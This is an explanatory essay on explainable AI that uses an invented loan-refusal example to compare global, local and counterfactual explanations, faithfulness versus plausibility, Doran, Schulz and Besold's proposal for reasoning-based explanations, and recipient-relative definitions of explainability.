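# Explainable AI as human-understandable rationale: how an explanation's content and its recipient's abilities decide whether it works

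## What it means for an explanation to work

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to give people the reasons behind a system's outputs. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for DARPA, dates the first explainable systems to the 1970s and 1980s. These systems followed hand-written rules, and their builders wanted them to describe their goals and strategies in words. A system that learns from data has no such list of rules. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) notes that its internal state can consist of millions of interdependent variables and is very hard to convey to a layperson in a usable form. The designer of an explanation therefore has to choose what to include, and for whom.

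An explanation can fail because its content leaves out reasons that affected the output or includes reasons that didn't. It can also fail when the content is right but the recipient, the person who is supposed to use it, cannot understand it.

### A loan refusal and its explanations

A small invented example is enough to show the main kinds of content. A lender's program scores applicants with the formula

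score = income in thousands of dollars − 10 × number of missed payments

and approves a loan at 40 points or more. One applicant earns $45,000 and has one missed payment on her record. She scores 45 − 10 = 35, and the lender refuses her. Two people now want an explanation: the applicant, and a credit analyst at the lender who has to answer for decisions like this one.

The simplest explanation is the formula itself and the threshold. The formula is a global explanation as Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) use the term in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a survey of 100 articles. They call an explanation global when it covers the whole model and local when it covers a specific result. The analyst can use the formula to work out the result for any applicant. He can also see that one missed payment weighs as much as $10,000 of income, and ask whether the lender's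 repayment records support that. The applicant can do the same calculation because it has two inputs and one subtraction. She could not do it with three hundred inputs, even though the formula would be just as complete. Doran, Schulz and Besold call a system interpretable when a user can study its workings mathematically in this way.

A feature contribution is a local explanation, such as "the missed payment lowered the score by 10 points". The applicant can use it mostly for checking. If the payment did arrive on time, her score should have been 45 and she has grounds to dispute the refusal. Without knowing the threshold, she cannot tell how close she was to approval or whether 10 points is a large difference. The analyst knows the threshold and can see that the applicant would have passed without the deduction.

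A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the output, with everything else constant. The lender would have approved the applicant with $5,000 more income (50 − 10 = 40) or with no missed payment (45 − 0 = 45), so she has two counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues want counterfactuals to help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. They look for the smallest change that flips the result, but accept that several different counterfactuals may be more informative, and that the choice among them may depend on the person's capabilities and on how changeable each input is. The income figure gives the applicant something to work towards. She cannot undo the missed payment, so the second counterfactual helps her only if the record is wrong. The analyst learns less from the two counterfactuals than from the formula. He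 can infer that a missed payment weighs at least as much as $5,000 of income, but not that it weighs as much as $10,000.

Even "$5,000 more income" does not specify an action. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that a person might ask for a raise, work more hours or change jobs. If the lender also scored length of employment, a new job would raise the person's income but lower their length of employment.

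Barocas and colleagues compare counterfactuals with an older practice. US credit law requires a lender who refuses an applicant to state the principal reasons, in practice no more than four, and official guidance suggests two ways of finding them. The lender can compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed or with all applicants. Suppose that those who just passed averaged $42,000 in income and 0.2 missed payments, while all applicants averaged $60,000 and 0.5. Compared with those who just passed, the refused applicant is 3 points up on income and 8 down on missed payments, so the main reason is her missed payment. Compared with all applicants, she is 15 points down on income and 5 down on missed payments, so the main reason is her income. Barocas and colleagues are not sure that lenders use either method, but the example shows that a factor's contribution, which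 looks like plain arithmetic, depends on the chosen comparison group even when the applicant and the program stay the same.

European law has changed since Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation contained no binding right to an explanation. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the case went to the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to the court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. According to NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, a legal commentary, the court found neither a complex formula nor a detailed step-by-step account sufficient, and suggested that firms could show how different data would have changed the score, which is close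 to a counterfactual.

Explanations can have other content, especially when a system works with text. Sun's doctoral thesis from Copenhagen, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), studies highlights that mark the important words of an input, free-text explanations, and chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a language model writes before its answer. An explanation can also consist of examples, such as an earlier applicant with $46,000 and one missed payment whom the lender also refused.

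### What people want when they ask why

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. Miller complained that AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation.

Miller found that people's questions are contrastive, meaning they ask why one thing happened rather than another. He calls the thing that happened the fact and the thing that did not the foil. People often leave the foil unstated, but what counts as an answer depends on it. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning. The same applies to the loan. If the applicant is comparing herself with a colleague who also earns $45,000 but has a clean record,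 the answer is her missed payment, because their incomes are the same. If she is comparing herself with her brother, who also missed a payment but earns $52,000, the answer is her income. A lender who gives every applicant the same kind of reason is guessing which comparison each one has in mind.

People also expect explanations to be selective. Any event has more causes than anyone wants to hear, so explainers pick one or two, preferring causes that are abnormal or that differ between fact and foil. Faulty seals seem a better explanation of the Challenger space shuttle's explosion in 1986 than oxygen in the atmosphere, because oxygen is present at every launch. People find causes more satisfying than statistics. In Miller's example, a student who asks why she got 50% in an exam gets little from hearing that most of the class got the same mark. What to include also depends on what the listener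 already knows. The applicant may need to hear first that the threshold is 40, which the analyst already knows.

Most of this evidence comes from people explaining human behaviour and everyday events, and Miller knew of no study at the time that used these human biases to select an AI system's explanations. The researchers he reviews also disagree about foils. Van Bouwel and Weber hold that some why-questions, typically those asked out of mere curiosity, have no foil and call for an unbroken chain of causes. The applicant almost certainly has a foil in mind, but an analyst auditing the formula may not.

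### Understanding, performance, trust and reliance

Researchers measure at least four different things to judge whether an explanation worked, and confusion between them is common.

Understanding is how well the recipient grasps the system's behavior. An experimenter can test it by describing a new applicant, with $52,000 and two missed payments, and asking what the program will decide (the correct answer is a refusal, because 52 − 20 = 32). Task performance is how well a person does the task the system supports. For the analyst, this is the share of loan decisions that turn out right. Stated trust is how much people say they trust the system, usually on a questionnaire, and reliance is how much they act on its output.

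Trust, reliance and performance can move in different directions. Suppose the program is right about eight of ten applications. An analyst who always follows it gets eight right, and his two errors are overreliance, which means following a system when it is wrong. Once he receives explanations, he follows the program on seven of the eight applications it gets right and overrules it on the other three, so he gets nine right. His reliance has fallen from ten applications to seven, but his performance has improved. He is also closer to appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. We can't predict from these figures how he would answer a trust questionnaire.

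Miller describes an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues in which users of a music site received song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (whether they were correct) and completeness (whether they covered all the causes). Complete but unsound explanations improved users' understanding of the recommender more than sound but incomplete ones did, but they also lowered trust. Users liked the incomplete explanations least, so Miller's point about selection should not be read as "shorter is better".

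Research on whether explanations raise trust has given ambiguous results. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) suggests that measurement is one cause, since researchers often do not separate attitudes from behaviour. Miller's *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) points out that most studies count a rise on a trust scale as a success, even though trust ought to fall if the model is poor, and the experimenters usually have no way of knowing whether participants should trust it.

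That objection depends on distinguishing trust from trustworthiness. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) defines trust as a person's attitude and trustworthiness as the property of the system that justifies it. The two need not match. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which people's expertise and personality predicted how far they trusted AI, so two analysts may well trust the same formula to different degrees. Users therefore have to calibrate their trust, as *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) puts it, to avoid distrusting a trustworthy system or trusting an untrustworthy one. People also trust a system to do something in particular, which *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls a contract. The analyst may trust the program to predict who repays without trusting it to treat applicants fairly.

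### Faithfulness and plausibility

People can trust an explanation that doesn't reflect how the system works. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on language-processing systems, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning behind the output, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. If the lender's letter gave the reason as "you changed jobs recently", many applicants would accept it, but it would not be faithful because the program's formula contains no job history. An explanation that the missed payment lowered the score by 10 points would be faithful, but an applicant who thinks one late payment is trivial may find it much less convincing.

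Anyone can check this against a two-term formula. With a learned model, researchers have to check indirectly, for instance by erasure, where they remove the input that the explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes. Removing the missed payment raises the score to 45 and reverses the decision, while removing the job change has no effect.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's ratings can't show whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and not need one. They don't accept improved task performance as proof either. They imagine a program that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the model when the highlights looked sensible and doubt it otherwise, so the highlights would improve their decisions while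 giving a false account of the model's reasoning.

Usefulness of that kind is not enough for some recipients. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue. People's preference for simple explanations adds to the danger, because it may lead them to favor a simple false explanation over a complicated true one. In experiments by Lombrozo that Miller reports, participants explaining a patient's several symptoms tended to choose one disease over a combination of diseases, even when the base rates they had been given made the combination more likely.

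Jacovi and Goldberg hold that no explanation can be perfectly faithful, because it approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information. They would instead ask how faithful it is for a given model, task or range of inputs. Sun also uses the concepts of faithfulness and plausibility, and adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps users achieve their goals. Her definition of plausibility is weaker than theirs, since an explanation only has to appear coherent and understandable, not convince anyone.

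### The recipient's abilities, knowledge and dispositions

Zhang and colleagues note that users' backgrounds can influence how well explanations work, but "background" covers several largely unrelated things.

Abilities are what a person can do with the information. Working memory limits how many terms of a formula she can compare at once, weak reading skills may keep her from understanding a dense letter, and poor eyesight may keep her from reading a colour-coded chart. Knowledge is what she already understands about the domain, such as whether a payment two days late counts as missed, and about AI, such as whether the score is a prediction and what data it is based on. Dispositions are what she is inclined to do. The one that matters most in this research is need for cognition, the inclination to engage in demanding thinking, which psychologists measure by questionnaire. An applicant with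 a low need for cognition may only glance at the lender's letter, even if she could easily follow the formula.

These problems need different remedies. A one-sentence definition can supply missing knowledge, but it gives someone who struggles with working memory more to keep in mind, and it does not help the applicant with the drawer.

Several experiments that compared groups of recipients measured their knowledge, such as training in AI, or their disposition, such as need for cognition, but not their ability. A difference between the groups therefore cannot show that one group was unable to understand the explanation. Its members may have lacked a concept or not cared to try.

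## Explanation as the machine's rationale: the proposal of Doran, Schulz and Besold

Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, start from the people who have to answer for a machine's decisions. They mention systems that estimate a person's weight from social media photographs or guess which part of the world someone comes from, and they imagine such guesses being used to predict who will quit a job, commit a crime or turn to terrorism. Few people would feel comfortable agreeing with such a system without knowing the reasons for its output, yet Doran, Schulz and Besold observe that many analysts accept it blindly.

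Doran, Schulz and Besold want an AI to give, along with its output, an explanation that people can understand and that expresses its rationale, meaning its reasons for reaching that output. An analyst could then check whether the argument is sound and whether any step conflicts with ethical or legal norms. Suppose a lender's program takes points off applicants who live in certain postcodes. The analyst can object to this only if the explanation mentions postcodes instead of giving a more respectable reason. The proposal therefore needs explanations that are faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, although Doran, Schulz and Besold do not use that word.

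### Counting "explain" in conference papers

The machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton had complained that papers use the term "interpretability" even though it has no agreed meaning. To quantify this, Doran and colleagues searched conference proceedings from 2007 to 2016 in four fields: computational linguistics (ACL), neural networks (NIPS), computer vision (ICCV and ECCV) and cognitive science (COGSCI). Their abstract mentions only paper titles, but the method they describe uses the proceedings. They searched for the strings "explain", "explanation", "interpret" and "compreh", adjusted the counts to make years and conferences comparable, and collected the words that appeared unusually often within 20 words of a match.

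COGSCI used explanation terms far more than the other three. At NIPS these terms were prominent in 2008 and rose slightly in 2016. The neighbouring words also differed. ACL papers paired explanation with features, examples and words, NIPS papers with methods, algorithms and results, and COGSCI papers with words such as "participant", "task" and "effect".

Those neighbours are a reason for caution about the COGSCI result. As Doran and colleagues point out, cognitive scientists set out to explain the mind, so many of their explanations concern a person in an experiment rather than how to make a program understandable. The search was also crude, since "compreh" matches "comprehensive" and "reading comprehension", and "explain" matches "explained variance" and "we explain this in Section 3". The counts are good evidence that the fields use these words in different contexts, but they can't measure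 how much researchers in a field care about explaining their systems, or whether their explanations are any good.

Doran and colleagues observed in the exercise that researchers use these terms sometimes when asking how a system works and sometimes when asking how it got from a particular input to its output. This observation became their distinction between interpretable and comprehensible systems, which a reader can assess without relying on the counts.

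### Opaque, interpretable and comprehensible systems

An opaque system makes predictions without showing the user how or why it got from inputs to outputs. A company may keep the workings secret when it licenses its software, or the system may be too complicated for anyone to understand its reasoning by inspecting the code.

In an interpretable system, the user can study and understand how the mathematics turns inputs into outputs. Doran and colleagues give regression as an example, because a user can compare the weights to see which inputs matter most. They also count as interpretable decision trees and linear classifiers, which assign a case to a class by which side of a boundary it falls on. They think most users probably can't interpret a deep neural network, which may learn its own features and transform them many times.

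A comprehensible system emits symbols along with its output, and the user relates them to the input. The symbols are usually words but can be pictures, such as a map that places similar data points close together. In the paper's main example, the input is a photograph and the symbols name objects in it. A user notices that such objects often occur together in a factory. The system doesn't provide the connection between the objects, the photograph and the output, so she supplies it from her own knowledge.

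This is why comprehensibility comes in degrees. The easier it is to put the symbols together, the more comprehensible the system. Someone who has been inside a factory can easily connect "conveyor belt" and "lathe", but someone who doesn't know what a lathe is will find it harder. Users also differ in strictness, from those who accept almost any link between the objects to those who accept only a tightly constrained one.

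A system can be comprehensible and still opaque. The network that names the objects in the photograph may have millions of weights that nobody can follow, but the user can reason about the names without seeing the weights. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, call such a system a "communicating black box". A weakness of the definition of comprehensibility is that it does not require the words to have played any part in producing the output.

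The same program can belong to different classes for different people. A lender's system is interpretable to the credit analyst who has its formula, but opaque to the applicant if the lender keeps the formula secret from her. If the lender's letter to her includes the words "missed payment", the system becomes comprehensible to her, even though the formula has not changed.

Doran and colleagues see a use for both comprehensible and interpretable systems, and illustrate it with a doctor. Most patients regard a doctor as a black box that turns symptoms and test results into a diagnosis. She explains the diagnosis to them as a comprehensible system would, through a few high-level indicators from the tests, without going into how the tests work. With her colleagues she is more like an interpretable system, because she can sketch the technical route from symptoms and results to the diagnosis,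 and they can check whether she weighed the evidence reasonably. She may also simplify for the patient, or leave out worrying details that have no bearing on the treatment, so Doran and colleagues do not list completeness among the traits an explainable system should have.

Their vocabulary did not settle the confusion Lipton had complained about. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 50 surveys and adopted different definitions. They require a comprehensible system to be interactive as well, so that a person can explore its workings step by step or correct it. A network that only prints the names of objects in a photograph would not be comprehensible under this definition.

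### From symbols to a finished explanation

Interpretable and comprehensible systems both leave the user to turn weights or words into an explanation. Doran and colleagues therefore propose truly explainable systems, which produce the explanation themselves by automated reasoning. The design adds a reasoning engine and a knowledge base to a comprehensible system.

In the factory photograph example, with details invented for illustration, the network outputs "factory" and emits the symbols "conveyor belt", "lathe" and "worker". People have written a knowledge base for this domain that holds relationships between concepts, for example that a lathe is a machine for shaping metal, that a conveyor belt carries goods, and that a place where workers make goods with machines is a factory. The engine searches the knowledge base for a chain of relationships that leads from the emitted symbols to the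 output. It produces something like "This is a factory, because it has workers, a machine for shaping metal and a belt for carrying the goods". The user receives a complete line of reasoning about things she can see in the picture.

Doran, Schulz and Besold sketch this system but do not build it. They expect help from neural-symbolic integration, which aims, among other things, to extract symbolic rules from neural networks, and from research on which forms of rules people find easy to understand. A language model that writes out reasons also spares the user from having to assemble an explanation, but fluent prose alone would not meet their definition, which makes reasoning central to producing the explanation.

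*A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (van Harmelen and ten Teije, 2019) includes this arrangement in a catalogue of ways to combine learning with reasoning. A learner turns data into symbols. After it has finished, a reasoner combines the symbols with background knowledge to reconstruct an explanation of the learner's result.

### How, why and the machine's own reasons

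Doran and colleagues argue that a rule from a decision tree is not an explanation, because rules show how a system decides but not why. The loan example makes this hard to accept in full. A refused applicant can learn from the rule "refuse anyone who earns under $50,000 and has missed a payment" why the lender approved her colleague, who has missed no payments, and not her. This is the kind of contrastive question Miller described.

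The rule includes no reason for counting a missed payment against an applicant. Perhaps people who have missed one payment default more often. A knowledge base could supply that fact, which would justify the rule to the applicant. But the program only subtracted 10 points and never used the fact, so the lender's justification, however good, is not the machine's rationale. The dictionary definition that Doran, Schulz and Besold quote allows an explanation to be either a reason or a justification, and here the two differ.

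A deduction follows rules, as a decision tree does. If the engine's output explains "why" and the tree's does not, it must be because the knowledge base contains relationships that the reader already accepts as reasons, and whether she accepts them depends on what she knows.

### Ten explanations for six pictures

Doran, Schulz and Besold argue for automating the last step mainly because they consider it dangerous that people with different background knowledge may arrive at different explanations of the same decision. The danger is real, but an early prototype suggests that a reasoning engine does not remove the choice between explanations.

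In *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies* (2017), Sarker, Xie and colleagues, including Doran, used three pictures of outdoor warehouses and three of indoor ones. Each picture came with a list of objects, such as road, window and truck, or shelf, ceiling and floor. The researchers linked these objects to an ontology (a formal hierarchy of concepts) with about 25,000 terms. They then ran a program that looks for descriptions true of every outdoor picture and of no indoor one.

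The program returned ten solutions. One was that the outdoor pictures contain a road. Others involved a window, a building or a land area, and two relied on the absence of a floor or a ceiling. Another was that the outdoor pictures contain a "self-connected object", meaning one that does not consist of separate parts. The ontology classifies roads this way, but a reader who doesn't know that would be puzzled, since a shelf is in one piece too.

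The same six pictures and knowledge base gave ten explanations, so somebody still has to choose one or write a rule for choosing. The knowledge base also affects the content of the explanations. In another test, Sarker and colleagues contrasted warehouses with workrooms, and the program described the warehouses as containing neither furniture nor industrial supplies. Furniture alone would not separate the two groups, because the ontology does not classify a shelf as furniture. An ontology that classified shelves as furniture could have produced a different explanation of the same pictures.

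The prototype also offers some support for Doran and colleagues. When Sarker and colleagues contrasted market scenes with warehouses and workrooms, one explanation was that the markets contain a "sentient agent", meaning a person. One warehouse picture also shows a person, a man driving a forklift, but its list of objects omitted him. They suggest that someone reading the explanation could notice the omission and correct the decision. A finished explanation can thus help a person find a mistake, although Sarker and colleagues did not test whether anyone would.

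### A valid deduction can be unfaithful

No neural network took part, so none of the ten descriptions could be faithful to one. The picture categories came from the dataset, and the researchers assumed for the demonstration that a trained network had assigned them. The program used induction, although van Harmelen and ten Teije's catalogue lists the prototype under deductive reconstruction. They define deduction as going from general statements to specific conclusions and induction as the reverse, and the program went from six examples to general descriptions.

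If a real network had sorted the pictures, it might have responded to roads, to ceilings or simply to daylight. A description that mentions roads would fit its answers as well as one that mentions ceilings. We would need an erasure test to tell them apart, such as painting out the road to see whether the network's answer changes.

Real deduction would not solve this problem, because it guarantees only that the conclusion is true if the premises are. In the factory example, the premises are that the photograph shows a lathe, a belt and a worker, and that such things make a place a factory. These premises can be true even if the network recognises factories by their strip lighting. The user would then receive a sound argument that the picture shows a factory, but not the network's rationale. This would mislead an analyst who wants to know whether the network will fail in a factory with skylights.

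The engine may be more informative when the network is wrong. If the output is "hospital" and the symbols are still "lathe" and "conveyor belt", the engine may find no chain between them, and that failure would be a warning to the user. But a large knowledge base might contain a far-fetched chain, perhaps through hospital workshops.

A deduction would be faithful if the network computed its output only from the emitted symbols, and if the relationships in the knowledge base matched the ones the network had learned. Rule extraction aims at something like the second condition. In 2018, Besold and Uckelman wrote that no method could ensure that a deep network's internal representations correspond to anything people would recognise as meaningful, and they called the correspondences that others had claimed accidental or misleading.

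### What the recipient still has to do

A user who is given a complete explanation doesn't have to construct one herself, but she still has to understand it. In Doran and colleagues' diagram of the traits people expect from explainable AI, which include trust, confidence, safety and fairness, each trait depends on both the user and the machine. Confidence in an interpretable system, they write, depends on the user's ability to understand how it maps inputs to outputs, and trust depends on her past experience with AI and her bias for or against it. Automated reasoning does not change the user's ability, experience or bias.

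Doran, Schulz and Besold also call it fortunate that current systems leave judgements about safety and fairness to people, who can stop an unfair recommendation. Soon afterwards they call it dangerous to leave explanation to people. The two statements are compatible if the machine explains and a person judges. But assembling an explanation makes a person look at the evidence, and if she receives a finished argument instead, she may just accept it. The paper reports no experiment with users, so we can't tell from it how often that would happen. *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum*, also from 2017, warned against letting the experts who know the models best decide what counts as a good explanation, and called for evaluation with studies of human behaviour.

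Besold later took part in such a study. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, started from Trepan, an algorithm that approximates a neural network with a decision tree. At each branch Trepan prefers the feature that best separates the classes. The researchers changed this so that the algorithm also favours general concepts, which they expected people to understand more easily. They gave each concept an information content,

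IC = 1 − log(number of concepts it covers) / log(number of concepts in the ontology)

and multiplied the feature's usefulness for separating the classes by (1 − IC). In their small loan ontology "loan applicant" covers 2 of 13 concepts, so its IC is 0.73 and it would keep only 27% of its usefulness. A feature that does not appear in the ontology keeps none.

Sixty-three volunteers, recruited from students and the researchers' friends and acquaintances, then worked with trees about loans or heart disease. The table gives the share of correct answers.

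| Task | Ordinary tree | Tree built with the ontology |
|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87% | 94% |
| Judge a statement about the tree | 78% | 90% |
| Say what someone could do to change the decision | 49% | 67% |

The volunteers also answered faster with the ontology trees. This is good evidence that background knowledge can make an explanation easier to use, at least for a well-educated group in which 28 people had a PhD and 47 already knew something about decision trees. Even with the ontology trees, a third of the answers about changing a decision were wrong. The volunteers also made more mistakes with larger and more complex trees, with or without the ontology.

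The change affected the content too. In a small loan tree that Confalonieri and colleagues show, the ontology version tests gender first, because gender is a more general concept in their ontology than being married or self-employed. It cannot include credit history or education, because the ontology has no concepts for them. An analyst looking for discrimination could draw different conclusions from the two trees, although both describe the same network. He would hardly notice the problem from the usual check of how often a tree agrees with the network, because two procedures can give nearly the same answers for different reasons. On average, the loan trees agreed with the network's decisions in just under 93% of cases with or without the ontology, and for heart disease agreement fell only from 89% to 88%.

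### The best reply

Doran, Schulz and Besold could best reply by accepting, as Besold and Uckelman's paper does, that explanations depend on the recipient, and by building this into their definition. Besold and Uckelman ask why a car is red. One answer is that it reflects light with wavelengths of about 625 to 740 nanometres, and another is that red is the owner's favourite colour. Both may be true, but neither explains anything to a person who wanted to know something else, and the first explains nothing to someone who doesn't know what a wavelength is. In their account, a reason becomes an explanation for someone when it is relevant to her question, lets her act in a more informed way and is close enough to the truth. They conclude that no single answer from a machine is certain to explain a decision to everyone.

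On this view, the reasoning engine could use the same symbols and knowledge base to derive a simple explanation for a patient and a technical one for her doctor. It should not look for one explanation that suits all users. Confalonieri and colleagues see ontologies as a way to tailor explanations, since a program can move up an ontology's hierarchy to a more general concept or down to a more specific one. Different explanations of one decision would be acceptable if each was true enough and suited its recipient.

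Besold and Uckelman leave open how true an explanation must be. They ask for explanations that communicate effectively, are sufficiently accurate and sufficiently truthful, and leave the user with the impression that her search for an explanation has succeeded. A convincing falsehood can also create that impression, so only the demands for accuracy and truth exclude it. An approximation may serve a patient well, but it is useless to an analyst looking for an unethical step if it leaves that step out. In the doctor example, colleagues can check how the doctor weighed the evidence, which suggests that the analyst would need to be able to examine the system's actual calculations as well as read the explanation that the engine derives from its symbols.

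## Definitions that depend on the recipient, and a test with heatmaps

Besold and Uckelman held that a reason explains something only to a person it suits. Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, tried to include that person in a definition that covers software in general. Their example is a car's navigation system that looks for the fastest way home. Its route leaves the freeway and rejoins it at the next opportunity, although the road in between has a lower speed limit. The driver wonders why. The reason is a traffic message about an accident on that stretch of freeway.

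### What a recipient cannot process

For Bohlender and Köhl, an explanation always concerns a particular matter, here the detour, and a particular target group, such as average drivers. A representation of information explains the matter to that group if and only if any representative member who processes it comes to understand the matter. An engineer can find the reason for the detour in the log of incoming traffic messages, but the log is too long and technical for an average driver. A map symbol marking the accident may be enough for her.

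A reason is not an explanation for someone who cannot process it. If the car announces the accident only by voice, a deaf driver receives no explanation, even though the announcement is accurate and other drivers understand it.

Bohlender and Köhl also require that the recipient actually understand, rather than merely feel that they do. They exclude made-up stories, because a faithful explanation must carry true information about the matter. They suggest testing understanding by its effects, such as whether an engineer can find and fix a bug after reading the explanation. But they warn that an engineer who is given the fix can also repair the program without understanding what was wrong.

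On this account, a system is explainable if someone or something can produce such an explanation of it, so a manual written by engineers is enough. This definition is much more permissive than Doran, Schulz and Besold's, under which a truly explainable system has to reason out the explanation itself.

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 publications, also made the recipient part of the definition. They started from a dictionary definition of an explanation as the details or reasons someone gives to make a thing clear or easy to understand. Because the audience determines both which details are suitable and whether the result is clear, their own definition opens with the words "given an audience". Under this definition, an AI is explainable if the details or reasons it produces make its workings clear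 or easy to follow for that audience. The definition does not require the details to be accurate, although their glossary associates explainability with an accurate stand-in for the system.

### Reasoning with what the recipient already knows

Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, break the process into parts. In words, their formula is

explainability = reasoning applied to transparent insights, given background knowledge

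and the outcome of this process is understanding. A transparent insight is something a person can see of how a model works, such as a diagram of a decision tree. If the tree is small, a recipient who knows how to follow the branches and what the features mean can do the reasoning herself. A diagram of a very large tree shows the model's structure just as openly, but many people can't reason about it. An algorithm then has to do that part for them, for example by finding a neighbouring branch that ends in a different prediction and reporting what separates the two.

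People who lack background knowledge can misread even a simple diagram. Sokol and Flach cite work by Bell and colleagues in which laypeople who saw a decision tree wrongly assumed that the feature at the top was the most important. Sokol and Flach propose questioning a recipient to find out whether she has understood, much as a teacher examines a pupil. They add that she must be able to apply what she has learned to new cases, since she could have memorised the answers.

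The case of the refused loan applicant shows that the two definitions are useful for different things. Under Bohlender and Köhl's definition, the lender's formula and threshold explain the refusal to credit analysts, and also to applicants if a typical applicant can do the subtraction and compare the result with the threshold. The 10-point deduction by itself explains the refusal only to analysts, and a letter that gives a false reason explains it to nobody.

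Sokol and Flach's formula shows more clearly what to repair. The lender's formula is the transparent insight, the threshold is background knowledge, and the subtraction and comparison are the reasoning. An applicant who can do the arithmetic but doesn't know the threshold only needs to be told what it is. If another applicant knows the threshold but gets lost in the calculation, the lender's program should do the reasoning and report that $5,000 more income would have been enough. If the lender keeps the formula secret and offers nothing in its place, neither applicant has anything to reason about.

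### Understanding as the basic concept

These definitions all rely on the concept of understanding, which Bohlender and Köhl admit they leave vague. Two philosophers argue that researchers should start with that concept. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, notes that philosophers of science have traditionally required explanations to be true. He thinks nobody can meet this requirement for the individual decisions of an opaque network. He argues that people can still gain understanding from an account that is partly false. A subway map misstates the distances between stations so that passengers can follow it, but it must show the right lines, stations and intersections. An engineer can use Newton's physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, although the theory is strictly false.

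Páez takes the ability to answer "what if" questions as a sign of understanding. Someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the earth knows why it is getting warmer, but he doesn't understand why unless he has some idea of what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped. Páez infers that a person can't understand a single decision of a model without some grasp of the model itself. This standard is hard for a refusal letter to meet. The applicant who learns that $5,000 more income would have secured the loan can answer one "what if" question, but she can't say what would happen if she earned $52,000 and missed two payments.

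In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) uses understanding to define the field's other terms. A stakeholder is anyone who builds, uses or is affected by a model. The model is interpretable to her if she can understand it well enough. It is explainable to her if it comes with a method whose output enables her to understand why it made its decision. She understands if she accepts the explanation and can use the causal information in it.

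This approach has the advantage of treating secrecy, complexity and a stakeholder's lack of technical training alike, since each can keep her from understanding the program. Fleisher's phrase "in a position to understand" also implies that an applicant who could follow the letter but only glances at it has received an explanation. Bohlender and Köhl's definition leaves this case open, since they don't specify how much attention a recipient must give an explanation to process it.

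Both philosophers limit how much falsehood they will accept. Páez wants approximations of a model to be as faithful as possible, with clear disclosure of where they fail, and he warns against misleadingly simple explanations fitted to what users like to hear. Fleisher holds that a lender owes a refused applicant the real reason. If the lender tells her that her income was too low, that must be what caused the refusal.

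### What an inspector could certify

If explainability depends on the recipient, it seems that no one can certify a program as explainable. A lender may want to advertise its program that way, but an inspector can only confirm that it is explainable to some people.

Bohlender and Köhl accept that explainability is relative to the recipient, but they still hope it can be certified. They propose judging an explanation by whether it works for a representative member of a group, someone with the group's characteristic knowledge and abilities. One driver who can't read maps doesn't show that the accident symbol fails for average drivers. An inspector could thus test a lender's refusal letters on a sample of adults with a given level of reading and arithmetic, and certify that the letters explain refusals to people at that level.

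This solution is weak because somebody has to decide who is representative. Bohlender and Köhl write that the status of the voice announcement depends on whether a person must be able to hear to represent the group. A lender that defined its typical applicant as someone who sees well and is confident with arithmetic could get a certificate for letters that many of its real applicants can't use. The inspector should therefore choose the groups, and treat people with a relevant disability as a separate group.

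He would also have to decide how many people in the sample must succeed. "Any representative member" suggests all of them, a standard that even Confalonieri and colleagues' improved decision trees did not meet. Fleisher's "sufficient degree" doesn't give a number either. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues concede that it is hard to measure understanding objectively, but point out that researchers can at least count how many parameters a simplification has removed. That count measures only how much smaller the model is, and even a three-branch tree doesn't help an applicant who doesn't know the terms on its branches.

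A more useful answer to the objection is to split explainability into parts. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, compare earlier definitions, including one that Köhl later helped to write, and derive nine requirements. Three of them are especially relevant to an inspector:

- Presentation: a representative of the target group must be able to comprehend the form of the explanation, such as its medium and length.
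- Content: she must be able to interpret what it means, which depends on such things as its relevance and complexity.
- Correctness: the explanation must follow from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings.

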